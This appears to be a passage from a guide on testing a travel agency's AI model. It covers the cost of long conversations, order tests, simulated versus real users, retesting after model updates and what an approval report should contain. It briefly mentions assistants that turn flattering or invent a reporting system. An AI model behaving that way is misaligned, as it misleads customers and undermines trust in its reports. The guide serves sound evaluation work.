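A long conversation of 100 turns requires about 1.6 million tokens of input, about the same as 200 short ones, and running 900 long conversations would cost about 4,300 euros. It is much cheaper to insert a finished history and generate only the last reply, as OpenAI did with its real conversations. The agency can do this for most long histories and run a few dozen conversations in full to see how the assistant's own replies affect what follows.

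Paying reviewers will usually cost more than running the model. A program can check the recommended hotels against the catalogue, but someone has to read the conversations to notice that an assistant has become flattering or has invented a reporting system. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which tested two models, two research assistants each graded all 56 conversations, a total of 1,120 turns.

The agency can match the effort to the possible harm. For an assistant that only suggests restaurants, two conversation orders and a few dozen requests may be enough. An assistant that spends customers' money or talks to people in distress justifies the full test, including long histories and human graders.

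### Whether simulated users are realistic enough

A common objection to these tests is that simulated users don't behave like real ones, which is a good reason not to treat the tests' failure rates as forecasts. The users in Anthropic's and OpenAI's simulations push the model towards failure, so everyday rates are probably lower. Simulations can also miss problems. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for weeks, and 12 or 20 turns with an invented character may not reproduce what happened to him.

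The objection that simulated users are unrealistic is weaker when the tester compares two orders, because the same simulator plays the user in both. An unrealistic habit, such as always writing in full sentences, will often affect both orders about equally, unless the habit depends on the order. For example, a real customer who receives a list of expensive hotels may state her budget at once, while the simulator states it only at the scripted turn.

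Real histories don't fully solve this either, because in the EUDAIMONIA continuations and in OpenAI's test, the customer's later messages responded to another model's replies. The best available approach is to use both kinds of test and check the simulator against the logs. If real customers reply with a question in 30% of their messages and simulated ones in 5%, the tester should adjust the simulator before relying on it.

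The agency can also run an order test with real customers. The assistant asks a randomly chosen half for their budget first and the other half for their destination first. The agency then compares how many customers in each group later change or cancel their hotel. Both orders should already have met the safety limits and, as with simulated users, every customer should stay in the assigned group. This is the most realistic test, but it is suitable only when a difference between the orders would do little harm.

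### When to test again and what to record

An approval applies to one version of the product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the versions of GPT-5 from 15 August and 3 October 2025 on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 93% on mental health and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism. A test from August would therefore have described the October version inaccurately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI also said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

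New models arrive quickly too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four successive Gemini Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. A buyer should ask the supplier for a fixed model version and for notice before it changes. The agency should repeat the order test whenever the model, the system prompt or the memory system changes, or a new tool lets the assistant do something new.

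A small regular test can catch changes that nobody announced. Suppose the agency has fixed the problem with late access needs, and the assistant now succeeds 95% of the time in that order. Each week the agency runs 50 conversations and investigates if seven or more fail. If nothing has changed, seven or more will fail in only about 1% of weeks. If the failure rate has risen from 5% to 20%, each week's test has about a 90% chance of detecting it.

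Whoever approves the assistant needs a report with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

| Part of the report | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Product | Dated model name, system prompt, reasoning setting, memory, tools, and whether the test used the API or the real interface |
| Conversations | Where they came from, how many there were, their lengths, and who wrote the user's messages and the earlier replies |
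| Orders | Which ones the tester ran, why, and how common each is in real use |
| Limits | The required success rates and differences, with the date the company set them |
| Results | The average, the worst order after a fresh set of runs, the margins of error, and how much repeated runs varied |
| Grading | Who or what graded the replies, how much of the conversation they saw, and how often graders agreed in each order |
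| Untested uses | The longest conversation tested, and any languages, customers or orders left out |
| Next test | The changes that require one, and the person responsible for it |
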